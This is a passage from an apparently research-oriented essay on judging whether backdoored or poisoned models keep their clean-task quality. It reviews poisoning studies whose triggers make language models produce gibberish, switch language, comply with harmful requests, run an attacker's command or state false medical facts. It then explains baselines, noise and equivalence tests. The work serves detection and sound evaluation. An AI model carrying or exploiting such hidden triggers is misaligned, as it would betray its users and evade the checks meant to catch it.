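The spillover claim is true of the average over the 12 models but not of every model. A rate of 1.38% is about seven outputs in 500, and the worst single version of the attack reached 6.6%, or 33 in 500. The benchmark claim seems to treat an average change as a maximum. Mistral-7B changed by 2.0 points on average, falling on MMLU and HellaSwag and rising on ARC-Challenge.

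Sun and colleagues attribute the benchmark changes to random fluctuation because many scores rose. That is plausible for ARC-Challenge, which has about 1,200 test questions. A score near 60% on that test has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a rise of 3.4 points is not strong evidence of improvement. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Gemma-2-9B's fall from 80.0% to 77.6% on HellaSwag is too large to attribute to the choice of questions.

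The poisoned examples may not have caused the fall. Sun and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the original model before any fine-tuning, so the 1,000 benign examples could also have changed the score. Yet they define a successful attack by comparison with a model trained on the clean data alone. They ran the three benchmarks for only one of the 16 versions of the attack, but averaged spillover over all 16.

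Benchmark accuracy may also stay the same whether the poisoning works or fails. Sun and colleagues ran most of their experiments with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. When they instead trained all the weights on three of the models, the average ASR fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. The benchmark scores stayed broadly similar, so they are a poor guide to which models had learned the attacker's behaviour.

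### Multiple-choice tests and long-form writing

The poisoned behaviour in PoisonForge appears in poems and stories, typically about 500 words long. In the benchmarks, the model doesn't write anything, because the test software only compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A poisoned model could therefore score as well as before and still write worse.

Small faults matter more in long outputs because they have more chances to occur. Suppose fine-tuning gave a model a 0.2% chance of becoming incoherent at each word. A one-word answer would almost never be affected, but the chance of at least one failure in 500 words would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Multiple-choice accuracy would not measure this, or repetition, contradictions between paragraphs, changes in tone or answers that stop too early.

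The tests also leave out the tasks most similar to the target. A model that has learned to put "1997" into poems might write stranger song lyrics or wedding speeches, even without mentioning the year. The spillover search would miss this because it looks only for the attacker's content. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss variants of that content, such as "Guatemalan" when the search is for "Guatemala".

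Some of the missing evidence would have been easy to collect. Sun and colleagues already had 500 outputs from tasks outside the attack, and those tasks come with example answers. They could have used ROUGE or a judge to compare the poisoned models' outputs on these tasks with those of models trained on clean data. They used a language model to rate how naturally the attacker's content fitted into the poisoned training examples, but not to rate the trained models' writing. A quality check should also cover poems that lack the attacker's content, since they made up about 61% of the poems on average.

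### Small numbers of poisoned documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Every experiment used a trigger, but the measures of clean performance varied.

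In their largest experiment, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to make a model produce gibberish, so they compared the perplexity of text generated with and without it. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, well above the rise of 50 that they treat as a successful attack.

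This comparison shows that the trigger works, but it does not test clean quality, because both texts come from the same poisoned model. If poisoning had made both slightly worse, the difference between them could stay the same. None of the 72 models was trained on entirely clean data, but the models trained with 100 poisoned documents, in which the backdoor did not work, could serve as a rough substitute for clean ones.

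A second experiment continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that the trigger would make it switch from English to German. Here, "clean accuracy" means the share of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent, so it measures spillover rather than the quality of the English. Poisoning did not change it. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that resembled the trigger. These sometimes caused a switch to German, but further clean training largely removed the problem.

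They then compared one poisoned Pythia model with the original on eight standard benchmarks. The largest difference was 1.0 percentage point, on the logic test LogiQA. On the same test, their score for the original model differed from the published score by 1.5 points, so a one-point difference is too small to attribute to the backdoor. The poisoned model had also gone through 995 steps of clean training after the poisoned ones. Clean training gradually weakened this backdoor, so it may have partly faded before the benchmarks were run.

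The third experiment produced much larger changes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, so that the trigger would make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They tested the original model, a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples, and one poisoned model on 100 questions per benchmark. ARC-Easy is a simpler version of ARC-Challenge, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and XSTest contains harmless questions that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

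| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA, correct | 76 | 58 | 69 |
| XSTest, refused | 6 | 29 | 39 |

On ARC-Easy, the poisoned model scored 20 points below the original but 25 points above the model fine-tuned without poison, so whether poisoning appears harmful depends on the comparison model. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned training set preserved more ability because it was more varied. In the main text, they describe the two fine-tuned models as performing similarly, which understates the 25-point gap. With 100 questions, the standard error of that gap is roughly seven points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

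Some of the loss may reflect the format of the models' answers more than their knowledge or reasoning. In this experiment, the models wrote an answer and a program searched it for the letter of the chosen option. Souly and colleagues found that the models, which were fine-tuned only on free-form answers, sometimes explained an answer without giving its letter. A benchmark that compares the probabilities of the options would not penalise this in the same way. Accuracy scores from PoisonForge and this experiment therefore measure somewhat different abilities, even when both use ARC-Challenge.

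The poisoned model refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, for a clean accuracy of 100%. A model that refused everything would get the same score, because the measure counts only refusals of harmful requests. The poisoned model also refused 39% of the harmless XSTest questions. The ten-point difference from the other fine-tuned model could be chance, but both refused far more often than the original.

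### Medical models

In medicine, a single false statement can matter more than a small change in average accuracy. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes an attack that changes 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers tested 1,025 such facts and reported that the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. The attack directly changes the model's output about a chosen subject rather than adding a backdoor with a separate trigger.

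A general benchmark is poorly suited to finding such a change. If a 1,000-question test had one question about the altered fact, a wrong answer would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and if it had none, accuracy would not change. Word overlap and perplexity could also miss the change because, as in the medicine example, a false statement can use almost the same words as a true one. To find the error, a tester would have to ask about the altered fact and check the answer against a reliable source.

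## Choosing the clean baseline

The same backdoored model can look damaged next to one clean model and unharmed next to another. One clean model might be the developer's original release, and the other a copy later fine-tuned without poisoned examples. Both comparisons are valid, but they measure different things. To isolate a backdoor's effect on clean quality, a researcher needs a clean model that differs from the backdoored one, as far as possible, only in the backdoor.

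### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| A published score | Does the model perform as advertised? | Different test software or settings, or a different training run |
| The original model before fine-tuning | Is the new model better or worse than the one it came from? | Fine-tuning of any kind |
| A clean model retrained with the same recipe | What did poisoning the training data do? | Chance variation between training runs |
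| The original model after equally long fine-tuning on harmless data | What did the backdoor add to the effect of fine-tuning? | Chance variation, and the choice of harmless data |

Only the last two baselines match the backdoored model's training. If the attacker trains a new model on poisoned data, the researcher trains a second model from scratch on clean data. If the attacker fine-tunes a finished model, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of it on harmless data for the same length of time.

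Here is an invented example. A model scores 80 on a benchmark. After fine-tuning on harmless data it scores 76, because it has lost some of its earlier abilities, and after equally long fine-tuning that implants a backdoor it scores 77. The backdoored model is three points worse than the original but one point better than the harmless fine-tune. The two differences are connected:

77 − 80 = (76 − 80) + (77 − 76), or −3 = −4 + 1.

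Fine-tuning lowered the score by four points and the backdoor raised it by one. Reporting only the net three-point loss would wrongly attribute the effect of fine-tuning to the backdoor. The benchmark tests by Sun and colleagues cannot separate the two effects because they use the original models as the baseline. Comparing with the original can also hide damage from the backdoor. If harmless fine-tuning had raised the score to 84 and the backdoored model had stayed at 80, the comparison would show no change, although the backdoor had lowered the score by four points.

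*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) contains a real example of this. It describes attacks that make code-suggestion models propose insecure code, and it tests clean quality on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table gives pass@50, the percentage of problems a model can be expected to solve at least once in 50 attempts, after three passes through the fine-tuning data.

| Model size | Original | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune |
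|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 14.59 | 17.68 | 14.63 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 28.05 | 31.71 | 34.30 to 34.76 |

The poisoned version of the smaller model performs as well as the original, and *TrojanPuzzle* concludes that the poison had a negligible adverse effect on it. But fine-tuning on clean data improved the same model by three points, so the poison may have cancelled that improvement. The poisoned versions of the larger model outperformed both the original and the clean fine-tuned version.

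The three-point loss is weak evidence of harm because it amounts to about five problems. After one pass through the data instead of three, the smaller poisoned model scored 14.22 and its clean counterpart scored 13.19. The poisoned model also scored higher after three passes when the models had only one attempt at each problem. The conclusion here depends on the choice of baseline, but even the matched comparison doesn't establish whether the backdoor reduced clean quality.

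Definitions in the literature can leave the choice of baseline unclear. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) write that a compromised model should closely replicate "the original model's performance", which could mean the performance of either the model before fine-tuning or a clean counterpart. Their formula for clean performance averages the poisoned model's scores and includes no baseline.

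Their notation is more helpful because it labels each model by its training procedure and its training data, either of which may be clean or poisoned. Some attackers change the procedure as well as the data, for instance by adding a term to the training loss. The baseline for the whole attack is then a model trained on clean data with the clean procedure. A model trained on clean data with the altered procedure, where that is possible, shows how much of the difference comes from the procedure alone.

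### Matching the training

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean examples and an attacker contributes 100 poisoned ones. If the poisoned examples replace clean ones, the backdoored model learns from only 900 clean examples. The clean model normally trains on all 1,000 originals, and a further model trained on the 900 alone would show whether losing the other 100 matters. If the attacker instead adds the poisoned examples to the full dataset, the backdoored model still learns from all 1,000 clean examples, but each pass through the data takes 10% more training steps. The researcher can match this by adding 100 harmless examples to the clean model's data.

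Papers use both arrangements. Ye and colleagues replace clean pairs of descriptions and molecules, so at their highest poisoning rate, 34%, the backdoored model has about a third fewer unaltered pairs than the clean one. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) adds poison to the clean data, so its baseline, trained with identical settings, has slightly less data, as the paper acknowledges. The mismatch is probably harmless when the poison is a tiny share of the data, but it could matter at 34%.

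The models also need the same number of training steps and the same settings, such as the learning rate. Fu and colleagues did this by training clean models on unpoisoned preference data with identical settings. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that write text by filling in masked words, reports that text from a clean model pretrained under the same setup had a perplexity of 11.74 on one dataset and 11.25 on another. This clean model is a suitable baseline for models that the attacker poisoned from the start. The same tables also include models backdoored by fine-tuning, for which a model fine-tuned on clean data for the same length of time would be a closer match.

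Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, went further and matched their clean and poisoned models at every stage of training. The models carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and the backdoor makes them run an attacker's command. Both kinds were trained from scratch at three sizes, each model on 100 billion tokens, with poison making up 0.1% of the poisoned models' data. All the models then received the same clean post-training, which taught them to follow instructions and use the command line.

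After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the correct first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and the exact command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the poison did not reduce capability.

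The pretraining average is less informative about working backdoors than it seems, because it includes a poisoning method that largely failed. With that method, the model produced the attacker's command on at most 3.2% of triggered prompts by the end of training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The post-training figures come only from the more successful method, but its rate was 92.7% for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for the other, and the clean scores combine both triggers.

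### Matching the test

Even when a clean model's training closely matches the backdoored model's, their scores are comparable only if both are tested the same way. Sampling settings alone can change a score far more than most backdoors appear to. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) tested image generators with and without guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow the requested class more strongly. The average FID of the same 25 models fell from 34.7 without guidance to 7.4 with guidance tuned for the best score. Tuning also changed which models did best, so whether a clean model scores better than a backdoored one could depend on the guidance setting.

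An FID comparison needs equal numbers of images, the same reference photographs, and the same metric software, including the code that prepares the images. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression and the choice of resizing method shifted FID by as much as some claimed advances in image generation.

Both models must also get the same prompts, because some prompts are harder than others. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026), which also uses a harmless fine-tune as a reference, gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompts and sampling seeds. Using the same seeds removes some of the noise when the two models are closely related. If they aren't, the tester needs more samples.

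Small tests of language models are especially noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models on mathematics tests with 20 different sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds more than three points. If a clean and a backdoored model were each run on the test once, a difference of that size would not show that the backdoor had affected quality.

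### How much clean models differ from each other

The simplest way to measure this noise is to compare a clean model with itself. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) generated 100 pictures of each of seven objects with a clean model, then another 100 of each with a different seed, and calculated the FID between the two sets. The FID ranged from 6.0 for clocks to 18.0 for cars. Without this reference, an FID of 17 between a backdoored model's cars and the clean model's would have looked like damage.

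They then compared 20 backdoored models with the same clean pictures. Ten used Textual Inversion, which leaves the network's weights unchanged, and ten used DreamBooth, which changes them. For each object, the Textual Inversion models' average FID was within 0.8 of the clean model's. The DreamBooth averages were between 66 and 95, far beyond the noise.

That result doesn't show that the backdoor did the damage, because teaching a model something harmless with DreamBooth might change it just as much. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this in another experiment, where they trained on six pictures. Between one and six of them showed the attacker's object, and the rest were ordinary pictures from the clean model. Training on six ordinary pictures would have given them the harmless fine-tune needed for comparison.

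Comparing a clean model with itself measures only the noise from sampling. Training is random too, since the seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, therefore uses reruns of the same recipe with new seeds as its control. In that study, training variation was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote.

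Dufour and colleagues measured both kinds of variation for image generators. They trained 25 copies of one model with the same recipe and different seeds, then generated ten sets of pictures from each. The 250 FIDs ran from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between models, or 1.3% of the average, and 0.14 between sets from the same model. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new pictures did. Extra pictures from one model would not reveal the variation between models. Larger models and longer training didn't remove this variation, which mostly stayed between 1% and 2%.

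If single clean models vary with a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.3%, or about 1.8%. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3.6% about one time in 20. Dufour and colleagues suggest treating gaps below about 2% as inconclusive, but elsewhere ask for a gap of 3–4% when results come from single runs. The stricter threshold is safer for comparing one clean model with one backdoored model. The FID changes of roughly 1% to 2% that Salem and colleagues reported for backdoored GANs fall below that threshold, although the 1.3% comes from one family of generators trained on ImageNet, and GANs may vary by a different amount.

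More runs help only if there are more of both kinds. If each run has a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between the averages of m clean and n backdoored runs is

s√(1/m + 1/n).

Hu and colleagues trained three seeds of each poisoned model but only one clean model per size. Their post-training averages cover six poisoned runs, so the difference between a poisoned average and the clean run has a standard error of 1.08s, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Six clean runs would reduce it to 0.58s. With only one clean run, adding poisoned runs can never bring it below s. The poisoned models' gain of 2.6 points on first words may therefore reflect an unlucky clean run. The spread among the poisoned runs could serve as an estimate of s, provided the poison doesn't change how much the runs vary.

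Giving both models the same training seed can reduce the noise. When Dufour and colleagues fixed the starting weights and the training noise and varied only the order of the data, the standard deviation between models halved, to 0.22. With everything fixed, it was 0.05. A backdoored model can't match its clean counterpart that closely, because its data differ by design. If poisoned examples replace clean ones, the remaining clean examples can keep their places in the order, but if poisoned examples are added to the clean data, the same seed will usually shuffle everything differently. One matched pair shows the effect for only one seed, so several pairs are still better.

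Suppose five harmless fine-tunes in the invented example scored 74, 75, 76, 77 and 78. The backdoored model's 77 is one point above their average of 76, but it is an ordinary result for this recipe, so the apparent gain needs no explanation.

### What researchers and users can conclude

A researcher with the training data and enough computing power can run these controls and estimate how the backdoor affected clean quality under a particular recipe, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. In the scenario Ye and colleagues describe, users try the model on ordinary tasks before deploying it. They have the model, their own test results and a published score.

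That score may come from the attacker, who in this scenario releases the model and advertises its performance on ordinary tasks. If the attacker measured the backdoored model honestly, the user's result will match the published one regardless of how the backdoor affected quality. The match confirms that the model performs as advertised, but the user still can't tell how a clean version would have performed.

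A score from an independent developer is a better reference, but a mismatch is still hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues retrained clean models whose scores differed from the published ones by up to 8.2 points. A user who saw a gap of that size could not tell whether it came from a backdoor, a different training run or different test software.

Users can judge a download better when it is a modified version of a well-known open model, because they can test the original themselves with the same prompts, settings and software. In the invented example, the original would score 80 and the download 77. If the test is large enough, they can conclude that the download is worse and decide not to use it. The lower score wouldn't show that it has a backdoor, since the harmless fine-tune scored 76.

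The two positions also call for different baselines when a paper claims that an attack is stealthy. A matched control shows whether the backdoor changed the model's quality. Whether a buyer would notice anything depends on what the buyer can compare the model with. In the example, the backdoor did no measurable damage, but a buyer with access to the original model could still reject the backdoored one for its lower score.

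## Absolute differences, signed differences and equivalence

With a well-matched clean model, a clean-quality test comes down to two scores and the gap between them. Let C be the clean model's score and B the backdoored model's. Papers express the gap in three ways:

signed difference = B − C

absolute difference = |B − C|

relative difference = 100% × (B − C) / C.

In BadGraph's main PubChem test, novelty was 61.2% for the clean model and 64.9% for the backdoored one. The signed difference is +3.7 percentage points, the absolute difference is 3.7 points and the relative difference is +6.0%. A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another, while a relative difference is the change as a share of the starting value. The two can differ widely. Ye and colleagues describe the rise in similarity on MoMu as no more than 10%, which is true of the 9.7-point difference but not of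 the 37% relative difference.

### What each difference hides

An absolute difference hides the direction of a change, which can help reveal a problem with the baseline. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined BackdoorBench, a benchmark that rates defences for image classifiers partly by how much they reduce accuracy. The rating counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so it hides the fact that some defences appeared to improve the model for three of the benchmark's 16 attacks. *TARE* traced these gains to a training setting that left the models undertrained, so that any further training helped. With that setting, three defences raised the accuracy of almost unpoisoned models by 1.84 points on average, whereas with the benchmark's usual setting they lowered it by 0.78.

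Absolute differences also make random noise look like an effect. If a backdoor had no effect on quality, and chance alone produced differences with a standard deviation of two points, the average absolute difference would be about 1.6 points regardless of the number of comparisons, while the average signed difference would approach zero as comparisons were added. But signed averages can hide real effects, because a rise on one test can cancel a fall on another, so a paper should also report the separate differences.

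Relative differences look large when the starting value is small. Zhu and colleagues report that 3M-Diffusion improved novelty on the PCDes dataset by 146.27% over the second-best model. The scores were 63.66% and 25.85%, a difference of 37.8 points. But their table lists another model at 35.60%, which reduces the gain to 28.1 points, or 79%.

A relative difference also depends on what the researcher counts. When accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, the share of correct answers falls by about 1% and the share of errors rises by 50%. Both figures are correct, but a user who has to correct the errors may care more about the rise in errors. Reporting both raw scores lets readers calculate either figure.

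Absolute differences are also hard to interpret when averaged across metrics. For the PubChem model, the differences in similarity, novelty, diversity and validity are 1.2, 3.7, 2.2 and 0.0, which average 1.8. Validity is always 100% for this model, so its zero lowers the average without providing any evidence about the backdoor's effect. Diversity is a distance and novelty is a share, so a one-point change in diversity isn't comparable to a one-point change in novelty. The problem is worse for image metrics. Averaging a change of 1.5 in FID with an LPIPS of 0.2 gives 0.85, nearly all of it from FID, because FID runs on a larger scale.

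### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Any measured difference includes some chance variation. The standard error estimates how much the difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the test, and it is used to calculate a confidence interval around the measured difference. For large samples, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true difference, as would about 90% of the 90% intervals.

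The usual significance test assumes that the true difference is zero and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were so. At the 5% level, a difference is significant if the 95% interval excludes zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is one, but the test was too small or too noisy to detect it.

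A weak test therefore makes a backdoor look harmless. If a researcher measured novelty with only 100 prompts per model, the standard error would be about 7.3 points, and a true change of ten points would be non-significant about seven times in ten. Researchers outside machine learning also commonly mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result.

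### The equivalence test

An experiment can show that a difference is probably too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. The researcher fixes an equivalence margin, such as five points, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, whereas the usual test assumes no difference. The standard procedure runs two tests, one against a rise of five points or more and one against a fall of five points or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can declare the models equivalent within the margin.

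This means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its end of the interval. The true difference cannot be beyond both limits at once, so the overall chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still about 5%. Drug regulators use the same rule for generic medicines. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic drug to the original must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

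Lakens distinguishes four possible results when a researcher runs both kinds of test. The figures below are invented, with a margin of five points.

| Signed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −2.0 to +3.0 | −2.4 to +3.4 | No | Yes |
| +3.0 | +1.7 to +4.3 | +1.4 to +4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| +6.0 | +3.5 to +8.5 | +3.1 to +8.9 | Yes | No |
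| +1.0 | −5.6 to +7.6 | −6.8 to +8.8 | No | No |

The second row describes a real but negligible change. The last describes an inconclusive result, although a paper that reported only a significance test would probably call it "no difference". Failing to show equivalence doesn't prove that the difference exceeds the margin. In the third row, for example, the true difference could still be four points.

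### Novelty on PubChem

Ye and colleagues repeatedly treat differences below 5% as small, so five percentage points is a reasonable equivalence margin to try, although they did not set one themselves. The calculation below assumes that each model generated one molecule for each of the 1,162 PubChem test prompts and that the results were independent.

Novelty counts only qualified molecules. With similarity scores of 86.3% and 87.5%, about 1,003 molecules qualified for the clean model and 1,017 for the backdoored one. The standard error of the difference is

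√(0.612 × 0.388 / 1,003 + 0.649 × 0.351 / 1,017) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 points. The 90% interval is therefore 3.7 ± 3.5, or roughly 0.2 to 7.2 points. It extends past five, so the test does not show equivalence. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 7.9 and includes zero, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level either.

The published scores are averages of three runs. If the three runs of each model were fully independent, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √3 to about 1.2 points, and the 90% interval would be about 1.7 to 5.7. The rise in novelty would then be significant, but the interval would still extend past the five-point margin for equivalence. With a six-point margin, the same interval would show equivalence, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before they see the result.

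### What the calculation leaves out

These intervals account only for randomness in generating molecules. Results also vary between training runs, but Ye and colleagues do not report by how much. If training alone gave novelty a standard deviation of two points, the standard error for three runs of each model would return to about 2.1 points and the interval to roughly 0.3 to 7.1. Estimating that standard deviation from three runs per model, rather than knowing it exactly, would widen the interval further, to about −0.7 to 8.1.

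Assuming one molecule per prompt may make the interval too wide. Zhu and colleagues averaged their scores over five molecules per description, and Ye and colleagues may have done the same. If the five were independent, the standard error for one run would be about 1.0 point instead of 2.1. If all five always passed or failed together, it would stay at 2.1, because the extra four would add no information. Molecules from the same prompt are probably partly correlated, which would put the standard error between these two values.

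*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error with such clusters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the clusters made the standard error about three times as large.

The three runs also share the same 1,162 test prompts. This is fine for a claim about those prompts, but dividing by √3 overstates the precision of a claim about new ones. Under the most favourable assumptions, with five independent molecules per prompt, three independent runs and no variation from training, the interval would be about 2.8 to 4.6, which is inside the margin. The published averages are not enough to determine which assumptions are right. Separate scores for the three runs would help, because their spread reflects variation from both training and molecule generation.

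Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend this approach, treating each training run as one observation. They re-examined a comparison of two training methods for an image model, with two runs per method and a margin of 0.01 on a detection score that ranges from 0 to 1. The methods differed by only 0.006, but the test had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would require about 12 runs of each. Halving the margin would raise that to 45. These numbers are rough because they are based on the spread among only four runs.

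Knopov and Shvai don't rely on their planning formula with fewer than five runs per method. Even five runs can miss rare failures. If a poisoned training recipe ruined one model in ten, five runs would have a 59% chance of including no ruined model.

### Pairing the prompts

Testing both models on the same prompts can narrow the interval without any extra training. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes much of that shared variation. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

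√(SE_B² + SE_C² − 2r × SE_B × SE_C),

where SE_B and SE_C are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual prompts. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing has the same effect as doubling the number of prompts.

For right-or-wrong answers, the difference in accuracy depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On a test of 1,000 questions, a clean model might score 51% and a backdoored one 49%, with the clean model alone right on 60 questions and the backdoored model alone right on 40. The difference is −2 points, and its standard error is about √(60 + 40) / 1,000, or one point. The 90% interval is −3.6 to −0.4, which is inside a five-point margin. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 2.2 points and widen the interval to −5.7 to +1.7, which extends past the margin, so the same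 answers would fail to show equivalence.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) develops a paired test for language models modified to run more efficiently. The test could detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%. It suits backdoored models equally well if the researcher keeps each model's answer to every question, not just its overall accuracy.

Novelty is harder to pair because a prompt counts only if its molecule qualifies, and the two models may fail on different prompts. One solution is to score every prompt by whether its molecule is both qualified and novel, which turns the PubChem comparison into 52.8% against 56.8%. Another is to resample the prompts with replacement many times, keeping both models' molecules for each prompt together, and recalculate the two novelty scores each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language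 Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because its reworded versions of a question are not independent. FID has no score for each picture to subtract, so its interval has to come from resampling the pictures or from repeated runs.

Pairing models by training seed is less reliable. In two comparisons of small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found that the scores of models with the same seed were negatively correlated (−0.23 and −0.44). With only ten pairs, these correlations could be due to chance, but they are not evidence that matching the seeds helped.

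### Testing many metrics at once

Ye and colleagues compare similarity, novelty and diversity at six poisoning rates on four datasets, which makes 72 comparisons, not counting validity. If no backdoor had any effect, we would still expect three or four of them to be significant at the 5% level. Researchers looking for damage usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, as Xu and colleagues do.

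Correcting for multiple metrics is appropriate when a paper claims that something changed, but it doesn't support a claim that nothing did. The correction requires stronger evidence before a difference counts as significant, so a paper could make more of its differences non-significant just by adding metrics and correcting for them.

If a paper claims that the models are equivalent on every metric, each equivalence test can stay at the 5% level, because the claim fails if any one test fails. Such a claim is hard to establish. If four independent tests each had an 80% chance of passing, all four would pass only 41% of the time. If the paper instead gives a separate verdict for each metric and highlights those that passed, Knopov and Shvai advise correcting for the number of tests, since some could pass by chance.

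Averaging the metrics avoids the correction but weakens the claim. In Knopov and Shvai's example, the overall difference of 0.006 was an average over five test sets. The difference was +0.028 on one set and −0.012 on another, both outside the margin of 0.01.

### Choosing a margin

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their average prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent within a margin of 0.02, and all ten within 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of five percentage points in advance and also reported results for three and seven, so readers who prefer a different margin can see whether the conclusion changes.

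A good margin is the smallest difference that would change what someone does. In medicine, researchers sometimes set the margin by asking patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which people with back pain said they felt "slightly better" rather than the same. For image generators, a researcher could show people sets of pictures with known differences in FID and find the smallest difference that affected which model they would use.

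*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used a similar method for text. A language model rated answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points, below any difference that the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot tests. The unmodified model also answered each of the 220 prompts twice. The average difference between the two sets of answers was −0.05, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to +0.08, so the measurement showed no bias towards either set. A backdoor study could use the same design, though the differences an AI judge flags as noticeable may not match those a user would notice.

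For molecules, the margin could come from a laboratory's needs. The clean PubChem model produces about 528 qualified and novel molecules per 1,000 prompts, so a laboratory that needs at least 500 could accept a loss of 28, or 2.8 percentage points. The laboratory has no reason to object to a gain, so only the lower end of the interval has to stay within the margin. A claim of stealth needs a limit in both directions, because a gain also departs from the clean model.

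When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference they have the resources to detect. Knopov and Shvai reject that fallback for their own method and treat the margin as a judgement about consequences. Their position is safer for backdoor research because a margin based on resources is wider for smaller experiments, so the smallest studies would have the easiest standard to meet.

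### A specimen results table

Miller recommends reporting signed differences, with their standard errors and intervals, beside the main scores. The table below applies that layout to invented results for a backdoored molecule generator, with five training runs of each model. Standard deviations across runs are in brackets, and all scores are percentages for clean prompts. The last row counts how often the attacker's fragment appears without the trigger. A real paper would give the attack success rate alongside the table.

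| Score | Clean | Backdoored | Signed difference, points | 90% interval | Margin | Runs of each model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 86.1 (1.0) | 85.4 (1.2) | −0.7 | −2.0 to +0.6 | ±3 | 5 | Equivalent |
| Novelty | 61.5 (1.8) | 65.0 (2.1) | +3.5 | +1.2 to +5.8 | ±5 | 5 | Equivalence not shown |
| Diversity | 32.9 (0.6) | 34.6 (0.8) | +1.7 | +0.9 to +2.5 | ±3 | 5 | Equivalent, with a small rise |
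| Attacker's fragment | 0.1 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.3) | +0.9 | +0.6 to +1.2 | ±0.5 | 5 | Larger than the margin |

The fragment has the smallest margin because each appearance is itself a fault, and even half a percentage point means five contaminated molecules in every 1,000. Its difference is smaller than those for novelty and diversity, but it is the only one in the table that clearly exceeds its margin.

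## Damage that averages hide

Two models can have equivalent average scores even though one fails badly on a small group of prompts. A backdoor is most likely to damage outputs for prompts close in meaning to the attacker's target, and a general test set contains few such prompts. Chen and Zhu give an example from an image generator whose trigger is meant to turn pictures black and white. When they asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat without the trigger, the backdoored model drew a cat in colour.

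### How a backdoor affects nearby prompts

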